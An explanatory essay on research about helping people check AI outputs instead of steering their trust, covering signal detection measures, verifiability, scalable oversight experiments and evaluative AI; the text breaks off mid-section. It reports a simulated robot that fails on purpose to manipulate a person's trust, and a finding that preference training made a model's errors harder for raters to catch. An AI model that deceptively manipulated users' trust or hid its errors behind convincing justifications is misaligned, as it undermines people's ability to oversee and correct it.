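# Helping users check AI outputs instead of steering how much they trust them

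## What is the difference between supporting verification and targeting trust?

People increasingly take advice from AI systems that are usually right but sometimes wrong. A doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a lawyer reading a summary of a case file has to decide whether to use it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have often treated this as a problem of trust. In their view, users who trust a system too much accept its mistakes and users who trust it too little reject good advice, so a good design brings their trust to the right level. Verification support instead makes each output easier to check, without trying to change how much users trust the system. Verifying an output means finding out whether it is correct without relying on the system itself.

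Suppose a researcher has a language model fill in a table of facts from forty papers, showing where each study took place, what method it used and what it found. Some of the cells are wrong. Both this kind of work and these errors are now common. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), an interview study, describes people who encountered invented publications, incorrect citations and inaccurate summaries. Their effort shifted from finding papers to checking the AI's account of them. Several found summaries hard to assess because the claims weren't linked to their source passages.

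A designer who targets trust would start with the gap between how much the researcher trusts the tool and how much they should. The tool might display the model's overall accuracy, add a reassuring explanation for a researcher who rejects too much, and show a warning to one who accepts everything. The designer would then judge the tool by a trust questionnaire, or by whether the share of cells the researcher accepts is close to the share that are correct. A designer who supports verification would put the source passage next to each cell, then measure how many wrong cells the researcher catches and how long it takes to catch them.

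SCILIRE, a system for building scientific datasets, has features that help users check its output. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes how the system compares each cell with the source document by approximate text matching and displays the strength of the match. The system also retrieves the three most relevant paragraphs, with the matching words in bold. The paper presents the match signal as a way for users to build trust, so one feature can serve both aims. But if a feature raises trust without helping anyone find errors, only a designer who wants maximal trust has a reason to keep it.

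### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's belief or attitude about how dependable a system is. Reliance is the user's act of accepting or rejecting an output. This distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on machines such as autopilots and process controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a person may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and argues that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI advice in the right cases.

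Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Lee and See give examples of both from before the current generation of AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost their benefits.

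Their remedy was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They credit calibration to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, but the ideal in its present form is usually traced to their review. They draw it as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. A trust target is any design objective stated as a level of trust, whether "as high as possible" or "on the diagonal".

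According to the review, though, trust should be more than correct on average. It should also have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments. A researcher with specific trust might believe the model about study locations and doubt it about main findings. If trust were specific to each cell, calibrated trust would amount to knowing which cells are right. The measures in use are often much coarser, such as one rating of the whole system or one acceptance rate.

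### How a system steers trust

A trust-aware system needs an estimate of the user's trust, a model of how events change that trust, and a rule for acting on the estimate. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example. A robot arm clears a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in. Dropping the glass carries the largest penalty for the team, so people who doubt the robot tend to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

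The robot cannot observe trust, so its planner treats trust as a hidden quantity θ between 1 and 7. Chen and colleagues learned two models from 222 people who reported their trust while watching videos of the robot. In the first model, θ rises after a success and falls after a failure. The second links θ to behaviour. A person's belief b that the robot will succeed with a given object is S(γθ + η), where S is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and γ and η are constants fitted for each object. The probability that the person leaves the robot alone is S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure). The planner updates its estimate of θ each time the person steps in or holds back, and it picks the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward for the team.

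Under the resulting plan, the robot moves the bottles first, lets trust build, and reaches for the glass last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass than they did with a robot that ignored trust and began with the glass. The robot in that experiment never failed, so raising people's trust also made it more accurate. Chen and colleagues then ran a simulation, without human participants, of a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. In the best plan, the robot tried the can first to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, the robot failed with the bottles on purpose, so that the person would be wary by the time it reached for the glass. This plan earned a higher average reward than a plan that maximised trust (−1.36 against −1.65). The simulated person steps in at the right moment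 but for a misleading reason, since the robot could have moved the bottles successfully. Nothing in the plan shows the person why the glass is the dangerous object.

More recent designs give the user more substantive information. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed cases with a simulated assistant. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The assistant therefore added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% and decision accuracy rose by up to 20%.

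That is a real gain for a trust-aware design, and the timing mattered, because showing the same explanations all the time helped less. But the system had users' own trust ratings, and users outside a laboratory seldom supply these or learn the right answer after every decision. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction history, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, with no extra computation behind it, did not help users with low trust. The explanations were at least relevant to the answer in question, and the system used the trust rating only to decide when to show them. Rewarding a system for the rating itself would invite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to track once it becomes a target.

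### Three users of an AI that is right 70% of the time

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 outputs, 700 right and 300 wrong. A user judges an output correctly by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

| User | Outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted (H) | Wrong outputs accepted (F) | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts 70% at random | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| B accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
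| C checks each one perfectly | 70% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A's score adds the right outputs that A happens to accept to the wrong ones that A happens to reject, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A and C both accept outputs at a rate exactly equal to the AI's accuracy, but C knows which outputs are wrong and A doesn't. A very unlucky user could accept 70% of the outputs, including all 300 wrong ones, and judge only 40% correctly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through the same arithmetic for an AI that is right two times in three and finds that the range of possible results is widest when the acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy. A matching rate therefore doesn't show whether the user can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

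Signal detection theory, a set of tools for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two things that an acceptance rate runs together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

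In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants looked for themes in word puzzles, and a hit meant spotting a theme. When a user judges AI outputs, H is the share of correct outputs they accept, and F is the share of wrong outputs they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the user tells correct outputs from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the user needs before accepting an output, so a user with a lower c accepts outputs more readily.

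For A, H and F are both 0.7, so d′ is 0 and c is −0.52. B and C have no finite values of d′ or c because z is infinite for shares of exactly 0 or 1. A more realistic version of C might accept 665 of the 700 right outputs and 35 of the 300 wrong ones. Acceptance would still be 70%, with 93% of outputs judged correctly, a d′ of about 2.8 and a c of about −0.2.

Researchers use the matching rate as a standard. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong, so the researchers treated 70% acceptance as appropriate. The group given the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, the group given three retrieved passages accepted 64.7%, and the group given an explanation that a language model had written to justify the answer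 accepted 86.5%. By the researchers' standard, the full article worked best, the passages led to too little reliance, and the explanations led to far too much.

If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, H and F can be estimated from the averages that Irons and colleagues report. People with the full article accepted about 91% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones, compared with 84% and 19% for people with passages and 98% and 60% for people with explanations. Sensitivity is similar across the three groups, at about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, but the criterion is much lower with explanations (−1.16) than with the article (−0.35) or passages (−0.07). These values are approximate because they come from group averages, but they fit the finding that overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The explanations seem to have made people much more willing to accept answers without making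 them much worse at telling right from wrong. People in that group also trusted the AI more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two, so a designer trying to maximize trust would have chosen explanations even though people who saw them accepted most of the wrong answers.

### When is it right to rely?

B looks careless but still beats A by 12 points. Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that blindly following an AI more often can raise expected accuracy even if discernment doesn't improve. Whether B is doing badly depends on what B could have found out.

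Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a way to calculate this. They work out the best score that a perfectly rational person could reach with the information available, and the best score such a person could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real user did. The gap between those scores is reliance loss, the price of following the AI too often or too rarely. Whatever remains of the user's shortfall is discrimination loss, the price of following it in the wrong cases. (Their framework counts only cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's, a detail that the three users leave out.)

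Suppose the material on the screen allows a perfect check. A user could then score 100% while accepting 70% of outputs, so A's entire 42-point shortfall is discrimination loss. Nobody who accepts everything can score above 70%, so B's entire 30-point shortfall is reliance loss. Now suppose the screen contains no information that helps users check. Accepting everything is then the best policy, so B gets the best possible score, and A loses 12 points by rejecting too much, even though A's acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy. Users who cannot check benefit considerably from a correct belief about the system's overall accuracy, which is the best argument for targeting calibrated trust.

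*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws a related distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a recommendation that turns out to be right or rejects one that turns out to be wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcome-graded terms. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a recommendation if the AI should be expected to do better than the person would alone, and rejects it otherwise.

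Fok and Weld prefer to grade reliance by strategy rather than by outcome, because outcomes are known only after the fact and can lead to opposite grades for identical decisions. They imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same AI prediction, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Similarly, a person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

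How good a strategy can be depends on the information behind the user's expectation. A user who knows only how often they and the AI have been right in the past will always side with the same one, and so can't do better than the more accurate of the two. An experienced photographer knows more than a camera's track record, and does better by generally relying on its automatic exposure but overriding it in snow, where it tends to err. Checking the particular output gives even more specific information. A strategy standard can therefore include both aims. Calibrated trust sets the user's expectation before they check an output, and verification revises it for that output.

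Judging outputs well does not guarantee a good final answer, because a user who rejects an output still has to find another. Fok and Weld illustrate this with Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is. By the outcome standard they rely on the AI equally well, yet Avery ends up at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both achieve complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Complementary performance is hard to achieve, and Guo and colleagues note that in many studies the team did worse than the AI by itself.

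These experiments typically use recommendation-driven support, in which the system gives an answer, often with reasons, and the user accepts or rejects it. Designers who want to help users check answers have proposed three kinds of change. Evaluative AI, also called hypothesis-driven support, gives evidence for and against the options a user is considering, without necessarily recommending one. Evidence-first presentation shows the user source material before the system's verdict and justification, or instead of them. Contestable outputs let a person challenge the grounds for a result, with a defined way for a good challenge to change it. The first two especially depend on verifiability, the extent to which the task and the material on the screen let a user establish that an answer is correct.

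## When is an answer easier to check than to produce?

Explanations often fail to help people who take advice from an AI, and sometimes they increase over-reliance. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the user verify the answer, which most explanations don't do. For example, a fraud detector might list the features of a payment that most influenced its prediction, but an investigator who reads the list still doesn't know whether the payment is fraudulent. The theory covers only cases where an AI makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. An engineer debugging the model may find the same list very useful.

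### Mazes and certificates

Their main example is a maze task that Vasconcelos and colleagues had used in experiments. The user has to say whether any open path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes or no. A user who sees only the answer can follow it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. A valid path proves that the answer is yes, so the user has to solve only the mazes where the AI offers no valid path. The user and the AI together can do better than either alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the user, because the user rejects the AI's mistakes and keeps the solutions that the user would have missed.

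Fok and Weld compare the maze with what computer scientists call NP-complete problems. In one of these, the solver must decide whether three colours are enough to colour a set of dots so that no two dots joined by a line share a colour. A hundred dots allow 3^100 colourings, which is about 5 followed by 47 zeros, and every known method can take exponentially long on the worst cases. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each line once. The finished colouring is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a "yes" quick to confirm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The comparison with the maze is loose, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly, but it holds for a person, who needs far longer to find a path through a large maze than to check one.

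Both checks can confirm that a solution exists, but not that there is none. A colouring that breaks the rule doesn't show that no valid colouring exists, and a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way out. When the AI answers "no", it has no path to draw, so the user must search. But if a flat maze has no way out, an unbroken line of wall separates the entrance from the exit, and the AI could highlight that wall. Whether a user can check an answer therefore depends partly on what the designer chooses to show.

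A small change to the question can make the drawn path nearly useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the user has to say which is closest. The AI picks one and draws a path to it. The user can confirm that the path is open but learns nothing about the distance to the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. Even with all three paths, the user can compare their lengths but can't see whether the AI missed a shorter path to one of the exits.

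Highlighting part of a text can be enough to verify one answer but not another. Suppose an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. A user who trusts the biography can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. The review opens by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted praise is evidence of a positive review, but it can't rule out a harsh verdict further down. To check the label, the user has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

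### How accurate does the check have to be?

Avery sorts 80% of images correctly and Blake sorts 50%. With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%, because they can recognize all its right answers. In general, a person who is right with probability h and can recognize all the right answers of an AI that is right with probability a will be right with probability a + (1 − a)h when using it. This assumes that the person alone does equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The gain is a(1 − h), so the weaker person gains more.

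The example depends heavily on perfect checking. Suppose Avery and Blake accept 90% of the AI's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 images, each of them accepts 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones and sorts the other 820 alone. Avery gets 90 + 656 = 746 correct, fewer than the 800 Avery would get without the AI. Blake gets 90 + 410 = 500, the same as without it. Checking raises accuracy only if the answers a person accepts are right more often than the person's own answers would be. Here only half of them are right, because the AI is wrong so often that even a fairly good check lets through too many errors.

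### Evidence for the theory

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 entries from 25 papers. For each entry, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance.

| Enables verification | Complementary performance | Entries | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting reoffending, income or fraud; spotting deceptive reviews; others |
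| No | Unclear | 3 | Sentiment, logical reasoning, image classification |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia, two sets of multiple-choice questions |

In the three unclear entries, the team beat both of its members, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Two of these entries come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which tested an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the paper's logical reasoning task, which used questions from a law school admission test. Explanations had helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no visible gain overall. People lost little by following the AI too often or too rarely, so Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to help users tell the AI's successes from its failures, which is close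 to what Fok and Weld recommend. The unclear entries also show that a team can achieve complementary performance without verification, so the theory has to be about what an explanation adds.

Every entry in the table with verification also has success, and no entry without verification has clear success. A match this neat calls for some suspicion, because Fok and Weld did the coding themselves after the studies had reported their results, and someone who knows that an explanation worked may be inclined to say that it made the answer checkable. Better decisions also follow almost by definition if an explanation lets users check an answer easily, and Fok and Weld concede that the theory may look self-evident. Its main claim is about which explanations allow a check, and in the clearest cases anyone can judge that in advance. For example, a drawn path can settle a maze question, but a list of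 influential features can't settle whether a prisoner will reoffend.

The cases in between are harder to code. Two entries involve multiple-choice questions about long documents, with a written rationale as the explanation. The table lists the rationales as enabling verification in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), where people did well, but not in the study by Parrish and colleagues, where people did badly. This difference may be justified, because participants in the first study could question a chatbot about a 5,000-word story, ask it for quotations and search the story for them. They had five minutes, too little time to read the whole story. They scored 77%, compared with 49% without the chatbot and 67% for the model at its best. Still, a coder who didn't know the results might have coded the two studies the same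 way. The table also counts the rationales for the law school questions as uncheckable, although a careful reader can work out the answer to a logic question from the text.

Bowman and colleagues ran a second task that fits the theory less well. Participants answered specialised exam questions with the same chatbot and no outside source. People using the chatbot again did better than either alone, scoring 75% against 57% for people alone and 66% for the best version of the model. They mainly checked for consistency, asking about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation in between, and looking for contradictions. Either this counts as verification, and a user can sometimes verify an answer using only the system's own statements and some judgement, or people can benefit from interactive explanations without verification. The results come from only four people per task, after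 the researchers dropped one person from each group who did better alone than the model. Checking for consistency was also fallible. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

The five successes also had an easier test to pass than the three unclear entries. Fok and Weld call those three unclear because people did just as well without the explanations. Bowman and colleagues had no group that saw only the model's answers, so nobody knows whether their study would have passed the same test. In *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), people played a trivia game with a computer teammate, trying to answer each question early as it appeared word by word. The table calls the explanation a rationale, but players saw ranked guesses, highlighted words and snippets from the documents behind the top guess.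 The snippets could be very effective. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw them answered correctly before half of the question had appeared, while no expert without them did so until at least 72% had appeared. The study compares players with and without each aid, but it doesn't compare the team's performance with the computer's alone, which a claim of complementary performance requires.

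### What later studies add

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written justifications help people spot its errors. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition-level maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The gap is about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, so the working may have made no difference. These students could already check many of the answers themselves. AI raters that had to respond without reasoning of their own improved from 55% to 85% when they saw the working.

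Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to score justifications from seven models. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the justification, so a rater who accepts everything gets 0.5. The most accurate models tended to score lowest, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not help consistently, but adding new information did. For maths, the added information showed where the model's other attempts at the problem disagreed. For factual questions, it identified claims that a stronger model had judged to be wrong or impossible to verify. This fits the theory fairly well, although the gains were below 0.09 and the method for factual questions requires the user to rely on a second AI's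 judgement.

One result counts against the broader claim that explanations help only through verification. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive text, a type of task that Fok and Weld class as uncheckable, and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. This is still compatible with the table, because people can improve without outperforming the AI. When the AI is much better than they are, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often.

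Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations* nonetheless recommends such explanations for visual reasoning and factual questions. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

### Faithful explanations and demonstrable answers

Much research on explanation has aimed at faithfulness, meaning that an explanation accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision this matters less than verifiability. The numerical weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful account of its prediction, but no user could check the answer by reading thousands of them. Even a short, clear and faithful account may not show whether the answer is right, as with the film review. An unfaithful explanation can still let a user check the answer. People often reach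 an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards, and if that argument is a valid proof, it establishes the answer regardless of how they found it.

This reasoning works best when the check is complete. If an explanation offers only partial evidence, the user has reason to ask why the system chose that evidence and what it left out, and a faithful explanation could help answer this. Faithful explanations can also reveal a bad method. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are too rare to help much, because a model can reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons. A diagnosis reached by a bad method may also still be correct, and a doctor who rejects it has to make another.

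Psychologists had already found a similar pattern in human groups. *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011) reports that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do. How they do it depends on whether one member can show the others that an answer is right, which Laughlin and colleagues call demonstrability. One member with the right answer to a maths puzzle can be enough to persuade the whole group, whereas a group deciding a question of taste or policy can only look for agreement. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) gives the example of Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster. He clamped a piece of the shuttle's O-ring material and put it in ice water. It stayed compressed, so everyone could see that the rings could not seal in the cold.

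As Fok and Weld summarise them, Laughlin's four conditions for a demonstrable answer are:

1. The group shares a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra.
2. The available information is sufficient for a solution within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
4. The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

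The third condition explains why the same display can work for one user and fail for another. In the trivia game, three experts rejected the computer's correct guess, Copernicus, although the snippet supported it. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the snippet's wording, which differed from the question's and contained a confusing "not". An AI's justification can also fail the fourth condition. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model through its training and found that raters became worse at catching some of its errors after a stage that trained it to give responses people prefer.

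### From testable code to predictions about people

The following order is approximate, because a specialist can check more than a layperson and a good display can move a task up the list.

1. Code that a machine can test. Anyone can run the tests without following how the model wrote the program, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.
2. Puzzles with certificates, such as mazes and colourings. A valid solution proves itself, while a failed one proves little.
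3. Factual questions with a trusted source. One passage can settle the answer if the source is right and the reader understands it.
4. Maths problems with written working. A reader who knows enough maths can follow the steps or redo them.
5. Questions about a long document. Quotations help to establish what happened in a story, but Bowman and colleagues' participants found the model less helpful when a question called for interpretation.
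6. Specialised questions without a source. The user can look for contradictions and draw on what they already know.
7. Diagnoses from medical images. A highlight in the wrong place is a warning, but a highlight in the right place doesn't confirm the disease.
8. Predictions of human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will default or a prisoner will reoffend. The outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance.

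For predictions about people, even the standard of success is open to dispute. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, still describes complementary performance as elusive and argues that judging teams by accuracy alone risks encouraging unfair decisions. A parole board can check the facts that go into a prediction, such as a prisoner's record, but has to decide before it can check the prediction itself. It therefore needs a substitute, such as the system's results in similar cases.

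## How does evaluative AI work, and does it improve decisions?

A parole board that can't check a prediction can still look at the evidence for and against release. Evaluative AI is meant to supply that evidence. Miller (2023) introduces the idea in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* with two imaginary friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence hardly ever offers an opinion, but asks what you have in mind, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

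Miller thinks most decision support works like Bluster, the adviser who recommends an option and justifies it, and a user who finds the reasons unconvincing gets little further help. Even a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why A rather than B?", gives only the case for A and the case against B. The user never sees the case for B, even if B is right. An evaluative system gives evidence for and against each option, including those its model rates as unlikely, and the user chooses which options to examine.

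### How people test hypotheses

Miller mainly argues that this design fits how people already make decisions. He starts from abductive reasoning, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described as forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how plausible they are. For example, a doctor notices an odd symptom, thinks of diseases that might cause it, looks for evidence that would support or rule out each one, and settles on the best fit, perhaps provisionally. New evidence can restart the process.

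The Data/Frame theory, which Klein and colleagues built from studies of expert decision makers, describes this in more detail. A frame is a person's working idea of what is going on, and the data are their observations and what they infer from them. Experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few likely frames, which they consider one at a time. The frame guides what they look for next, and they adjust it to fit what they find. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that names an answer and gives only reasons in its favour does little to help people find evidence against it.

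A user who receives a recommendation also has to work out why the system made it. A doctor, for example, has to understand the system's diagnosis as well as what is wrong with the patient. Conventional explanations describe the system's reasoning, while an evaluative system gives evidence about the patient. But that evidence also comes from a model, so the doctor may still wonder whether the model has weighed it properly.

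Miller's example is an interface for diagnosing skin lesions. It lists seven diagnoses and puts the likely ones in bold. In the example these are melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, though Miller admits that the three would be unlikely to appear together. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding. However, the shortlist is itself a form of advice, because it gives the doctor less reason to look at diagnoses that aren't in bold, even if one of them is right. The design may therefore still cause doctors to fixate, though less strongly and on three answers rather than one.

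*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, with a web application that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. The evidence consists of visual concepts that a doctor would recognise. *Domain 2*, a supplement to a user study on skin cancer diagnosis, lists seven of these concepts, including reddish structures, irregular pigmentation and a whitish veil.

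Miller thinks evaluative AI suits medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. For decisions made at scale, he thinks recommendations may work better. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options is likely to take more effort than reading one answer. But he argues that people will engage more when they control what they examine and when the tool fits how they naturally think. He expects evaluative AI to work better than cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they see a recommendation but still explains only the recommended option.

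### Weight of evidence

To build such a display, a designer needs a measure of how strongly each fact supports each option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use weight of evidence, a measure that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is:

woe(h|x) = log[P(x|h) / P(x|not h)]

P(x|h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(x|not h) is the probability of seeing it if one of the alternatives is true instead. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 gives a positive weight, which supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against it. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the amount by which the evidence changes the log odds:

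log odds of h after seeing x = log odds of h before + woe(h|x)

Suppose a doctor puts the odds of basal cell carcinoma at 1 to 2, a probability of one third, before looking at the details. In this invented example, bleeding is three times as likely with the carcinoma as with the alternatives, and itchiness is 0.6 times as likely. The weights are the natural logarithms of these likelihood ratios, about +1.10 and −0.51. Adding them to the log of the starting odds is the same as multiplying the odds by the ratios, so the new odds are 0.5 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.9, a probability of 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The evidence favours the carcinoma by 1.8 to 1, but the diagnosis is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A doctor who saw only the weights, without the starting odds, could easily miss this.

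The sum is correct only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose bleeding and a scab each have a likelihood ratio of 3, but bleeding lesions nearly always form scabs. If the lesion has both, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 4.5, or a probability of 82%. If the scab adds no new information, the odds should be 1.5, or 60%. Le and colleagues used a classifier that treats features as independent, although a house's age and the quality of its kitchen are probably related.

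A weight also depends on the alternatives. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing between Covid, influenza and pneumonia. If a fever is about equally common in all three, its weight is near zero for each, although it is good evidence that the patient is ill. To allow for the user's own knowledge, Le and colleagues multiply each weight by a factor for its importance. If dense hair around a lesion has a high weight, a clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant can in effect multiply that weight by zero.

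When all the options start with equal odds, the model predicts the option with the highest total weight. A user who sees the weights for every option can therefore still find the recommendation by adding up the bars. A weight is also much harder to verify than a path through a maze. A user may be able to confirm that a house is 58 years old, but not that this age favours a medium price as strongly as the model calculates.

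### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 laypeople online and asked them to judge the prices of 12 houses. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among low, medium and high prices. The recommendation group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. The explanation-only group saw the same weights without the prediction, so they had to work out which price the weights referred to. The hypothesis-driven group could see the weights for all three prices, but not the prediction. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six, and did not tell the participants.

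| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Completion time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Sensitivity (d′), estimated | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Criterion (c), estimated | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The Brier score here is the average squared difference between a participant's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The last two rows are rough estimates from the group averages, where choosing the same price as the model counts as accepting its output.

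The hypothesis-driven group followed the model's errors much less often than the recommendation group and rejected somewhat more of its right answers. The explanation-only group avoided the model's errors about equally well, but it rejected far more right answers and could hardly tell them from wrong ones. The hypothesis-driven display therefore seems to have done more than make people reluctant to agree with the model. The hypothesis-driven group also had the best Brier score and took no longer. This is the strongest experimental result in favour of evaluative AI.

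The gain in the Brier score was small, and no group did well. Every group's average was worse than the 0.25 a participant would have scored by putting 50 points on their preferred price for every house. "Over-reliance" is also a doubtful label for the two groups that never saw the prediction, because Le and colleagues measured how often these participants agreed with the model, and someone guessing at random would agree a third of the time. Nobody judged the houses without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the same mistakes people would have made on their own.

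A model that is wrong half the time also makes recommendations look especially bad. Suppose each group kept the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance while the model was right with probability q. The shares of appropriate responses, meaning right outputs accepted and wrong ones rejected, would then be:

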